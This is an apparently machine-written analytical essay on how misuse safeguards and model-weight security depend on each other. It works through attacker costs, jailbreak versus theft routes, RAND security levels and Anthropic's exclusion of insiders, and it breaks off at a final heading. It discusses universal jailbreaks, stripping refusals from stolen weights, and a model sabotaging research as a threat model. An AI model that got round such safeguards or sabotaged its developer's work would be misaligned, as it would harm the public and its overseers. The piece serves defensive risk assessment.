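# How misuse safeguards and model-weight security depend on each other

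## Two routes to a hosted model's dangerous capabilities

AI developers use two defences to keep a model's dangerous abilities away from people who would use them for harm. Deployment safeguards apply to customers, who reach the model through the developer's product, while weight security is meant to stop thieves from copying the model itself. Developers generally promise both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI systems, found deployment measures in all twelve of the safety policies that companies had published, and weight security in eleven. However, it is far from obvious that either defence is worth much while the other is weak. One simple argument is that neither is, because an attacker needs only one way in.

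### What a thief gets that a customer does not

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is for practical purposes a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which hold whatever the model has learned to do. To run the model, a person needs the weights, the architecture (the plan for how the weights combine) and enough computing power. Someone with all three can also change the model by training it further.

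Training a model costs far more than running it. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for running such a model. These prices will have changed since 2024, but someone who steals the weights still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The architecture doesn't offer much protection either. RAND judged it harder to keep secret than the weights, because it contains far less information and many more employees have to know it.

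To sell access to a model without giving away its weights, a developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers of such a hosted model send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and receive only the answers. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.) Because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, the developer can intervene at several points. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to these interventions. The developer can train the model to decline harmful requests, monitor for customers trying to reach a dangerous ability, restrict risky models to vetted users, and reduce access for anyone who keeps triggering the monitors. These measures and account bans are the deployment safeguards.

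The most important misuse safeguard at present is probably the classifier, a separate program trained to recognise harmful exchanges. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described in May 2025 how its classifiers check both the request and the answer in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Slower programs search the traffic afterwards for attempts that got through.

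A stolen copy lacks nearly all of these safeguards. The classifier ran on the developer's servers, and the thief has no reason to run one. The monitoring team receives no record of the conversation, and there is no account to close. The copy keeps its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can train the model again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes extra training that produces a "helpful-only" version of a model, which OpenAI uses when testing for dangerous abilities. This shows that further training can remove refusals, but not that everyone could do it easily, since a thief would lack OpenAI's staff and data.

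Developers accept that someone with a model's weights can get around most of its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives this as a reason for protecting weights, because "access to model weights allows removal of most safeguards". Anthropic likewise wrote that compromised weights "could allow users to access our models without deployment protections". NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly observed that there is less capacity to monitor use and misuse of a model whose weights are openly available than of one behind an API or a web page. A developer can monitor a stolen copy no better than a released one.

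An attacker who cannot get a model's weights can try to jailbreak the hosted version. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a hosted model to give help its safeguards should block. A jailbreak that extracts a single fact from a chemistry textbook gives an attacker almost nothing, and Anthropic says its strongest safeguards do not aim to prevent it. The company worries about universal jailbreaks, which it describes as extracting detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a domain. A person planning a weapon needs help with a long series of steps, so a jailbreak that works only once is not enough.

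### The scale for weight security

Weight security covers every measure that stops unauthorised people from copying the weights, including encryption, guarded data centres, limits on which employees can access the files, and checks on suppliers. RAND listed 38 ways of attacking the weights, in nine categories, and proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It defined each level by the kind of attacker a system should stop, and most discussion now uses these labels.

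| Level | Attack the system should stop | Who might mount it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who try every target at once |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Attempts by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Famous criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
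| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, for the handful of targets they care about most |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has all the controls of SL1 and SL2. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its attacker, but for SL5, RAND requires only that one "could plausibly" claim this. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

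The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from an industry task force, aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an SL5 attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

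Two cautions apply to anyone who uses the scale. In the announcement of its report RAND (2024) offered the levels as guidelines, with no suggestion that they were a compliance regime, so "we are at SL3" is a developer's judgement about itself unless someone outside has checked. The other caution matters more here. RAND left the misuse of legitimate APIs outside its study. A high security level therefore carries no information about how hard the hosted model is to jailbreak, and a developer could reach SL4 with a product that answers anything. (Anthropic's similarly named AI Safety Levels are a different thing. ASL-3, for instance, has one standard for security and another for deployment.)

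The two defences overlap in one place, the handling of extraction and distillation, which are among RAND's 38 attacks. In these, the attacker uses the hosted model's answers to reconstruct or imitate it, without ever entering the developer's network. RAND's SL3 therefore includes blocking suspicious queries and capping how many requests one set of credentials can make. These measures apply to customer traffic and look much like deployment safeguards. An attacker can also bypass the hosted model altogether by stealing the research ideas behind it and training another dangerous model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has a separate five-level scale for that problem.

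### The argument in both directions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, observed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) that a person can use a model in two ways. Either the developer controls the weights and can put safeguards around them, or the user controls the weights because someone published or stole them, and can easily switch the safeguards off. Preventing misuse therefore requires closing both routes.

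If a developer has superb classifiers but mediocre security, a criminal group could copy the weights and run them on rented machines. The classifiers would then give no protection against that group or anyone it passes the copy to. If instead no intelligence service could steal the weights, but a universal jailbreak for the product takes only an evening to develop, people who want help with a weapon can use the jailbreak. They don't need to steal the weights, so securing them doesn't prevent this misuse. "Weakest-link coupling" means that the value of each defence depends in this way on the strength of the other.

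The conclusion that closing one route is worthless without closing the other goes further than Stein-Perlman's sentence. He says that both must be closed to *prevent* misuse, which is hard to dispute, but closing only one may still reduce it. If a house has an open window, locking the front door may still keep out everybody who cannot climb. Closing one route is worthless only if the people it stops can use the other, and the main objection to the argument is that they cannot, because the two barriers face different attackers.

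Easy jailbreaks cancel the value of weight security only to the extent that the harm is one a customer could cause by asking the model for help. Most of the dispute is about one such harm, help with a biological weapon. But weights can be worth stealing for other reasons. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard chiefly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, where much of a model's value comes from the developer's own use of it and serving customers matters less. A rival state would want those weights whether or not the public version was easy to jailbreak. Google DeepMind also recommends especially high security for models that can speed up AI development.

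Bad classifiers leave a developer exposed until it improves them, but a single lapse in security can permanently undo a model's safeguards because nobody can recall a copied file. Anthropic expects people to find new jailbreaks and believes it can fix them quickly, partly by training new classifiers on synthetic variants of the attack. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

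### From "not capable" to "capable but safeguarded"

For some years, this had little practical importance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An inability case is based on tests showing that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A red-teamed case allows for the possibility that it can, and is based on evidence that the safeguards hold when skilled testers attack them. As long as an inability case is sound, misuse safeguards and weight security matter little, because neither jailbreaking the model nor stealing its weights would give an attacker a dangerous capability, such as help with building a weapon.

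Within about three months in 2025, four developers stopped relying on the argument that their models were unable to give dangerous help with biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the standard as a way of preventing misuse both by making the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and by protecting the weights. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its assistant that can browse and act on the user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company had classed as "High" for biological risk, a class meant for models that could give a novice meaningful help towards a known threat. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) followed on 1 August. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised it as saying that the model may have reached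 an early-warning threshold for giving significant help to actors with few resources. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI announced in August that Grok 4, on sale since July, had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a refusal policy with special emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons.

Most of these statements were hedged. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm and was acting as a precaution. It used nearly the same words for GPT-5's reasoning model in August. Stein-Perlman thought the companies had never properly shown the previous generation of models to be harmless. The 2025 statements therefore mark a change in what developers were willing to claim,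 and the capability itself may have arrived earlier or later.

The change of claim is enough for the coupling argument. A developer that can no longer say "our model could not help" has to say "our safeguards stop it from helping", which is true only of the hosted model. To cover a stolen copy, the developer must add a claim about security. Stein-Perlman found that all four companies made both claims about extremists but not states, and he doubted several of the claims. The change persisted into August 2026, when OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models as High in biology and chemistry, and also in cybersecurity.

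To judge whether a developer's misuse safeguards and weight security fit each other, an assessor should first calculate how much risk remains when one route is shut and the other is open. The simplest version of this calculation treats all attackers alike, so the assessor should next sort them by the barrier that stops them, then trace how weights stolen by a capable group could reach people who could never have stolen them. The developers' frameworks are of little use before this point, because a promise of security means little until the assessor knows which attackers it has to keep out. The assessor should then estimate how strong each barrier is now and adjust those estimates for any protection that survives in a stolen copy and for the help attackers can already get from open-weight models and other tools. The assessor needs these adjusted estimates to make a sound choice about which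 defence to strengthen.

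## Calculate whether one open route cancels the other defence

The calculation is simplest for a single attacker with a fixed budget, b. Let J be what this attacker would have to spend to jailbreak the hosted model. Let T be the cost of theft, which covers stealing the weights, removing the copy's refusals and paying for computers to run it. Since either route is enough, the attacker gets access if the budget covers the cheaper one:

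b ≥ min(J, T)

The worked examples that follow all use invented figures, and nobody should read them as estimates of what a real attack costs.

Suppose the attacker has $5 million, a jailbreak costs $50,000 and stealing the weights costs $20 million. The attacker pays for the jailbreak. If the developer improves its security until theft costs $200 million, the attacker still uses the jailbreak. If the developer instead improves its classifiers until a jailbreak costs $10 million, the attacker can afford neither route. But the better classifiers stop this attacker only because theft already costs more than the attacker has. If theft cost $1 million, the attacker would steal the weights instead.

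| Jailbreak cost (J) | Theft cost (T) | Does the $5m attacker get access? |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $20m | Yes, by jailbreak |
| $50,000 | $200m | Yes, by jailbreak |
| $10m | $20m | No |
| $10m | $1m | Yes, by theft |

Comparing the effort an attack takes with the attacker's resources is an old idea in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the effort needed to get round a protection its "work factor". The paper's example is a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer trying a million passwords a second would get through all of them in less than half a second.

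Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the work factor of many protections can't be calculated directly. When an attacker can't feasibly try every possibility, they have to find a mistake in the implementation or wait for the hardware to fail, and how long that will take is very hard to estimate. Jailbreaks and thefts are mostly like this, so an estimate of J or T should be a wide range. The range is still useful if the answer is the same at both ends. The $5 million attacker, for example, gets in whether the jailbreak costs $5,000 or $500,000.

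The same paper recommends "separation of privilege", which means requiring two keys to open one lock, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes. An attacker who had to defeat both of a developer's defences would need J + T, and the attacker with $5 million would fail at the original prices. Deployment safeguards and weight security do not combine in this way, because each blocks a separate route to misusing the model and an attacker needs only one.

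### From costs to probabilities

Because the costs are so uncertain, it often makes more sense to work with chances of success. Let p be the chance that an attacker succeeds by jailbreak and q the chance of success by theft. If the two are independent, the attacker fails only when both attempts fail, so the chance of getting access is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose better weight security cuts q from 0.4 to 0.1. If jailbreaks are easy, with p at 0.9, the attacker's overall chance falls from 0.94 to 0.91, a drop of 0.03. If jailbreaks are hard, with p at 0.1, it falls from 0.46 to 0.19, a drop of 0.27. The same security work therefore reduces the attacker's chance by nine times as much for a developer with good classifiers.

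In general, a cut in q reduces the overall risk by the size of the cut multiplied by (1 − p). That is zero only when p is 1, so weight security is "worthless" only if a jailbreak is certain to succeed. Likewise, the effect of a cut in p is proportional to (1 − q), so each defence reduces risk more when the other is strong.

This is the reverse of defence in depth, where an intruder has to get through two barriers in turn. The intruder's chance of success is then p × q, so cutting q by 0.3 lowers it by 0.27 when p is 0.9 but by only 0.03 when p is 0.1. Strong weight security cannot make up for weak classifiers in the way that a strong inner barrier makes up for a weak outer one.

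*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) extends the same expression to an internet user who faces any number of attacks, and multiplies it by the chance that nobody rescues the user, as a bank does when it notices a fraudulent transfer. A developer can similarly stop a jailbreaker by closing their account before the project is finished, but cannot do this to someone running a stolen copy. Monitoring customers therefore makes weight security more valuable. If it stops half of the jailbreakers in time, p falls from 0.9 to an effective 0.45, and the cut in q is then worth 0.165 instead of 0.03.

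The gain depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose p is now the share of a group of attackers who can jailbreak the model and q is the share who can steal the weights, with p at 0.5 and q again falling from 0.4 to 0.1. Under independence, the developer gains 0.15. If everyone who can steal the weights can also jailbreak the model, the gain is zero, because the attackers who can no longer steal the weights can all jailbreak the model instead. If nobody who can steal the weights can jailbreak the model, the gain is the full 0.3. The weakest-link argument is therefore strongest when the people who can use the better-guarded route can also use the easier one.

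The formula also assumes that an attacker tries both routes. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, by Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, reports experiments in which an attacker had to win at least one of several targets and a defender had to hold them all. In the version where the player who committed more to a target always won it, attackers struck a single target at random more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicted. An attacker who tries only one route and chooses it well succeeds with probability equal to the larger of p and q. If p is 0.9, cutting q from 0.4 to 0.1 then gains the defender nothing. If the attacker chose at random, the same cut would lower the chance of success by 0.15 whatever the value of p, but attackers seem unlikely to choose at random against a hosted model, since anyone with an account can find out fairly easily how hard it is to jailbreak.

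### A population of attackers

A developer faces many attackers at once, so it has to estimate how many get in and which ones. Suppose there are 1,000 small groups with $20,000 each, 50 criminal groups with $2 million each and 3 state services with $1 billion each. Suppose also that theft costs $5 million and that J and T are the same for every attacker, though this is unrealistic.

At a jailbreak cost of $10,000, all 1,053 groups have access. Better classifiers that raise the cost to $100,000 shut out the 1,000 small groups, although the criminal groups and the three state services can still afford the jailbreak. The state services can also steal the weights, but this doesn't make the classifiers pointless, because theft gives access to only those three groups.

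| Jailbreak cost (J) | Theft cost (T) | Small groups with access | Criminal groups with access | State services with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5m | 1,000 | 50 | 3 |
| $10,000 | $2bn | 1,000 | 50 | 3 |
| $100,000 | $5m | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| $3m | $5m | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $3m | $1m | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| $2bn | $5m | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $2bn | $2bn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With jailbreaks at $100,000, raising the cost of theft from $5 million to $2 billion keeps out no one else, so additional weight security is useless for now. The existing weight security is still useful, because if the cost of theft fell to $15,000, as it might once somebody published a stolen copy, all 1,000 small groups would have access again.

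Differences in attackers' budgets don't make the surplus weight security useful either. As long as J and T are the same for everyone, only the smaller one matters, so a theft cost of $5 million keeps out exactly the same groups as a theft cost of $100,000 would. The mistake is using one pair of costs for all attackers, when each attacker should have its own J and T. Florêncio and Herley point out that attackers may have different cost structures, so the best attack for one is not the best for another. They use this to explain why several kinds of attack on the same asset exist side by side.

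Suppose a disgruntled employee has $20,000 and enough access to the developer's systems to steal the weights for $5,000. Better controls on staff might raise the cost of theft to $1 million. If a jailbreak costs $100,000, these controls leave the employee with no affordable route, though they do nothing about the small groups, who could never have stolen the weights. If a jailbreak costs $10,000, the employee can still afford one. The two defences therefore depend on each other for this employee in a way they do not for an outsider with no prospect of theft. An assessor has to sort real attackers by the costs they face before these calculations mean much.

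The share of groups shut out does not measure how much harm is prevented, because some groups are more dangerous than others. Suppose that a criminal group poses ten times the danger of a small group, and a state service a thousand times. Together, 1,000 small groups, 50 criminal groups and 3 state services then pose 1,000 + 500 + 3,000 = 4,500 units of danger. Shutting out the small groups removes 95% of the groups but 22% of the danger. If state services would never use the model for this kind of harm, the total would be 1,500 units and the reduction would be 67%. The correct figure depends on what each group would do with access, which cannot be inferred from the argument about costs.

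### Why weakest-link reasoning predicts too much harm

The term "weakest link" has a precise meaning in economics that comes from work on public goods, such as flood protection, which benefit everybody no matter who pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered other rules, including a weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the amount, and a best-shot rule, under which the largest does.

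The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer systems and illustrated them with the defence of a city. If the city relies on one wall that everyone helps to build, its strength depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will cross at the lowest point, the city has a weakest-link defence. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it has a best-shot defence. In the weakest-link case, neither of two builders gains by working harder than the other, and a planner who cared about both would want them to put in equal effort. Similarly, an AI developer would keep J and T level, which need not mean spending equally on them. This advice is sound only if every attacker has the same two costs.

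Weakest-link reasoning has a poor record of predicting how much harm people suffer. Florêncio and Herley set out to explain why most internet users have glaring weaknesses yet come to little harm. They cite a survey in which 90% of people used the same password for several accounts, and estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year. They argue that a criminal who attacks people in bulk needs a method that is profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Careful users make an attack less profitable, and if there are enough of them, criminals abandon it and careless users escape too. Security against mass attacks therefore depends more on the sum of everyone's efforts than on the weakest link.

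Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, traced the exaggeration to a confusion in logic. Blocking every possible attack is sufficient for safety, but it is necessary only against someone who will keep trying until every attack has failed. If one treats it as necessary for everybody, then blocking some attacks is no better than blocking none, and almost every security measure has a marginal benefit of zero. Going from "both routes must be closed to prevent misuse" to "closing one is worthless" is the same step. According to Herley, the all-or-nothing view is right where an attack costs nothing or the attacker's gain is infinite.

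The reassuring part of this analysis probably does not apply to the theft of AI developers' model weights. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who have singled out one victim, attackers with motives other than money, and "advanced persistent threats" (well-resourced intruders who pursue one target for a long time). A state service that wants a particular company's weights falls outside their analysis on all of these grounds. A weight thief also already knows which companies to attack, whereas ordinary cybercriminals have trouble picking out the few profitable victims among two billion internet users. The low rate of hijacked accounts is therefore not evidence that model weights are safe.

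The method carries over better than the reassurance because it considers the attacker's potential gain as well as the cost of the attack. Varian models a contest between a defender and an adversary by comparing each side's cost of effort with the value it places on winning. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to keep the attacker from trying again. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to make as much effort as it can.

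In the minimum-cost model, b should therefore be the most an attacker would be willing to spend, which can be far less than it has. A state service with $1 billion that values help with a weapon at $4 million has a b of $4 million, so it won't attack if each route costs $5 million. It might pay much more for the weights than for a jailbreak, because it could also use the weights for other things.

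Herley's condition about attacks that cost nothing is fairly plausible for jailbreaks. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak pays for the search, but someone who copies it from a web forum pays almost nothing. In the invented population, with J at $100,000, if one criminal group published its jailbreak, all 1,000 small groups could get back in until it stopped working. An assessor therefore needs to know what it costs to copy a jailbreak as well as to find one, and how quickly the developer blocks public ones. Herley also observes that attacks that spread widely are very visible and so attract more effort from defenders, which is somewhat reassuring.

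### The cheapest route can change

Closing one route changes what attackers do next. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, give the example of British bank cards. When the banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in sales made without the card rose steeply. The banks had correctly expected losses from lost and stolen cards to drop within the UK, but had not foreseen how quickly fraudsters would move to places without the new protection.

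The invented state services would do the same. If all they want is the model's help, they have no reason to steal the weights while a jailbreak costs $3 million and theft costs $5 million. If the developer's classifiers improve until a jailbreak costs $10 million, theft becomes the cheaper route, and the developer should expect more attempts on its weights. Any estimate of the new classifiers' benefit therefore has to exclude attackers who will switch to theft.

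Böhme and Moore model this as a game played in rounds. The attacker knows what each attack costs, picks the cheapest and strikes only if it is profitable. The defender is uncertain about these costs, but can see which attack succeeds and then block it. In one numerical example, a defender with moderate uncertainty and only one chance to invest blocks 12 of 25 threats and gets a 31.2% return on its security spending. A defender who can add protection later blocks nine at first and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but gets a 52.8% return. Waiting to see where attacks come can therefore be sensible.

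However, each successful attack in that example costs the defender $25,000, on an asset worth $1 million, and the defender carries on afterwards. Some jailbreaks may be like that, but a theft of weights is not, because it is irreversible. Böhme and Moore also say that their model leaves out the harm insecurity does to the public, which is the main concern when the risk is a biological weapon. Their result gives a developer some reason to learn from jailbreaks as they occur, but none to wait for the first theft before improving weight security.

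### Measure sustained use

A single harmful answer is much easier to get than sustained help, and J and p should refer to sustained help. Herley similarly distinguishes having a stolen bank password from getting the money. Such passwords reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar, because banks can reverse most transfers and a thief needs an accomplice to turn access into cash.

Suppose a weapons project needs 20 separate answers and each request has an 80% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that all 20 requests succeed on the first attempt is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. If the attacker can try each request up to three times, the chance of getting each answer rises to 99.2%, and the chance of getting all 20 rises to about 85%. Account bans and monitoring can therefore matter a great deal even if they don't change the success rate of a single request, because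 they limit how often someone can try.

This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. That assumption fails with a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who has one can expect it to work on most of the requests. In that case, p is roughly the chance that the attacker finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it working until the project is finished.

Which route takes less effort also depends on how long the project lasts. Van hamme writes in *Jailbreaking*, a blog article for a security firm, that attackers who use prompts must constantly adapt as defences change, while altering a model they hold is a one-time effort with lasting results. He was writing about openly available models, but a stolen copy offers the same advantage.

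Suppose the developer closes each jailbreak after a month, finding a new one costs $50,000, and theft costs $1 million at the start plus $10,000 a month to run the copy. For a six-month project, jailbreaks cost $300,000 and theft costs $1.06 million. For a three-year project, jailbreaks cost $1.8 million and theft costs $1.36 million. The two routes cost the same at 25 months. If the developer starts closing jailbreaks within a week, they cost the same at just under five months, and theft is cheaper for any longer project if the attacker is able to steal the weights.

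## Sort attackers by the barrier that stops them

Most people who might misuse a hosted model could never steal its weights. A lone extremist can type requests into a chatbot and copy a published jailbreak, but has no way into the developer's network, so the quality of that network's security makes no difference to what this person can do. An intelligence service can probably get past both the safeguards and the network's security, and may not need a chatbot's help with a known weapon. The main objection to the weakest-link argument is that if the two barriers stop such different people, a weakness in one does not necessarily make the other useless.

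Attackers take the easier route, so the barrier on that route is the one that has to stop them. For the extremist, only the difficulty of jailbreaking, J, matters, but for an engineer who works with the weights every day, the difficulty of theft, T, may be far lower than J.

### What each class wants and can do

RAND's five security levels give a rough idea of who could steal model weights. The rest of this table is a judgement about what each class of attacker would want and could sustain.

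| Attacker | RAND level that should stop its thefts | What it wants from the model | Could it steal and run the weights? | Could it sustain a jailbreak? | Barrier that binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors and small extremist groups | SL1 | Months of help with a known weapon | Almost certainly not | Only by copying or buying one, or by a lucky find | Deployment safeguards |
| Organised crime | SL2 to SL3 | Help with hacking and fraud; something to sell | Possibly, if security is below SL3 | Probably, for a while | Deployment safeguards for help; weight security for resale |
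| Corporate spies | SL3 | The model itself and how it was built | Possibly, if security is below SL3 | Yes, but with little reason to | Weight security |
| Insiders | SL3 | Money, revenge, a cause, or whatever someone is forcing them to fetch | Some could, cheaply | Some have no need of one | Weight security and controls on internal use |
| States | SL4 to SL5 | Secret, unlimited or modified use; faster AI research | The strongest probably could | Yes | Weight security, at SL4 or SL5 |

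For known biological weapons, Anthropic worries mainly about lone actors and small groups. Its February 2026 risk report assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making such a weapon is complex. Anthropic thinks the attacker would most likely get this help by using a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search, rather than one the attacker discovers alone or buys. Well-resourced terrorist organisations belong in a separate class, because weight security has to stop them as well.

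Organised criminals mostly want money. A hosted model can already help with hacking. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations in which AI agents scouted networks, broke in and took data, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was taken. Criminals could also sell stolen weights. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, Banerjee suggests that a state might pay $100 million or more for them, but he doubts they would be worth much while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Running a copy for a few people would cost little compared with stealing it, but Banerjee thinks that even a state such as Russia lacks the hardware to undercut the developer by selling access to the public.

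Corporate spies have little use for a jailbreak, because they can buy ordinary access and safeguards mostly block answers that a company doesn't want. Stolen weights may not be very useful to them either. As Banerjee points out, weights reveal the architecture but not much about how the developer trained the model, which a competitor would probably find more useful. An exception might be a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since the thief could try to extract secrets by questioning it.

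Insiders are the hardest attackers to sort by barrier. An employee who works with the weights may be able to copy them with almost no effort or expense, and may also have legitimate access to a less restricted version of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of very capable future models account for internal tools that are less restricted than the product. An employee with such a tool can misuse the model without jailbreaking it or stealing the weights, so an assessor who considers only misuse safeguards and weight security will miss this person.

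The weakest-link argument applies best to attackers who could either jailbreak a model or steal its weights, mainly criminal syndicates and well-resourced terrorist organisations. If a developer has good classifiers but only SL2 security, a syndicate that cannot jailbreak the model may be able to steal the weights instead. SL2 security does not make the classifiers less useful against a lone extremist, as long as nobody else gives the extremist a copy of the weights.

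### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Anthropic has used a version of this objection to narrow its own security standard. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal weights. It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's reason is that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to the harm these excluded attackers can do.

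The term "internal employees" covers fewer people than it seems to. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. A sophisticated insider is anyone, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard still covers "basic" insiders, who have neither kind of access.

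Anthropic gave its reasoning in the policy's changelog, and repeated it in the edition of July 2026. It considered the two abilities that trigger the standard. One is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The argument has four premises:

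1. The weapons danger depends on large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model.
2. A universal jailbreak is likelier than a theft to give them that access.
3. Relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights.
4. The danger from a model that can replace an entry-level researcher generally comes from the model sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

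Anthropic concluded that neither danger warranted protection against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

The premise about large numbers is reasonable for this kind of model. Anthropic defines the weapons threshold by what someone with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise, could achieve with the model. Very few such people want to commit mass murder, so the risk depends heavily on how many of them can get the model's help. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a million people with unguarded access would seriously attempt to make a weapon. A jailbreak that reached two million people would lead to two attempts on average. If 100 employees could each take a copy for personal use, the average would be 0.0001, and with 3,000 employees it would be 0.003.

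A jailbreak may well also be likelier than a theft to give many people access, since anyone can copy a jailbreak from a web forum, whereas stolen weights reach many people only if the thief passes them on. But published weights cannot be recalled, so such a leak, though rarer, could still do more harm. The premise also becomes less useful as the classifiers improve. Anthropic was in effect using the weakest-link argument in its own favour, reasoning that stopping insiders adds little because the product is the easier way in. A week later it released a model behind classifiers meant to make the product a hard way in. The better those classifiers work, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft.

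Many people have also had unguarded access without a jailbreak or a theft. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable kind of weapon-seeker it worries about. The disclosure fits the view that wide access matters more than theft by a few employees, but it also shows that an estimate of wide access based only on jailbreaks can miss tens of thousands of people.

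It is harder to judge whether only a few employees could steal the weights, because Anthropic has not published a number. Stein-Perlman considers the exclusion dubious and thinks it probably covers many insiders. The definition gives him some support, since it includes people who don't have access but could request it. He also argues that a company vulnerable to many insiders is vulnerable to many outsiders, who can hack an insider and use that person's access. The standard still requires Anthropic to stop criminal groups however they get in, including by taking over an engineer's account. But if the controls would not stop the engineer from copying the weights, Anthropic could probably stop the group only by noticing that someone else was using the account.

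The premise about AI research is the weakest of the four. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security had to suffice until a model could cause "dramatic acceleration", meaning roughly two years of AI progress in one. A model just short of that would be very useful to a rival laboratory or a state, apart from any sabotage it might also commit. It is also odd that Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard at the entry-level researcher threshold if theft had so little to do with the danger there. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry treat insiders differently once AI can automate research, so that even employees with the highest level of access cannot cause a catastrophe.

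The timing has drawn as much criticism as the reasoning. Stein-Perlman notes that the exclusion came just before Anthropic had to meet the standard, and presumes that the company could not meet the old version. Anthropic's published explanation covers only the threat models. Neither the timing nor the explanation shows whether Anthropic would have complied without the change. The timing doesn't make Anthropic's argument false, but Anthropic was loosening a requirement that was about to apply to it, so an assessor should test the argument's premises before relying on its conclusion.

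### The dispute over cloud providers

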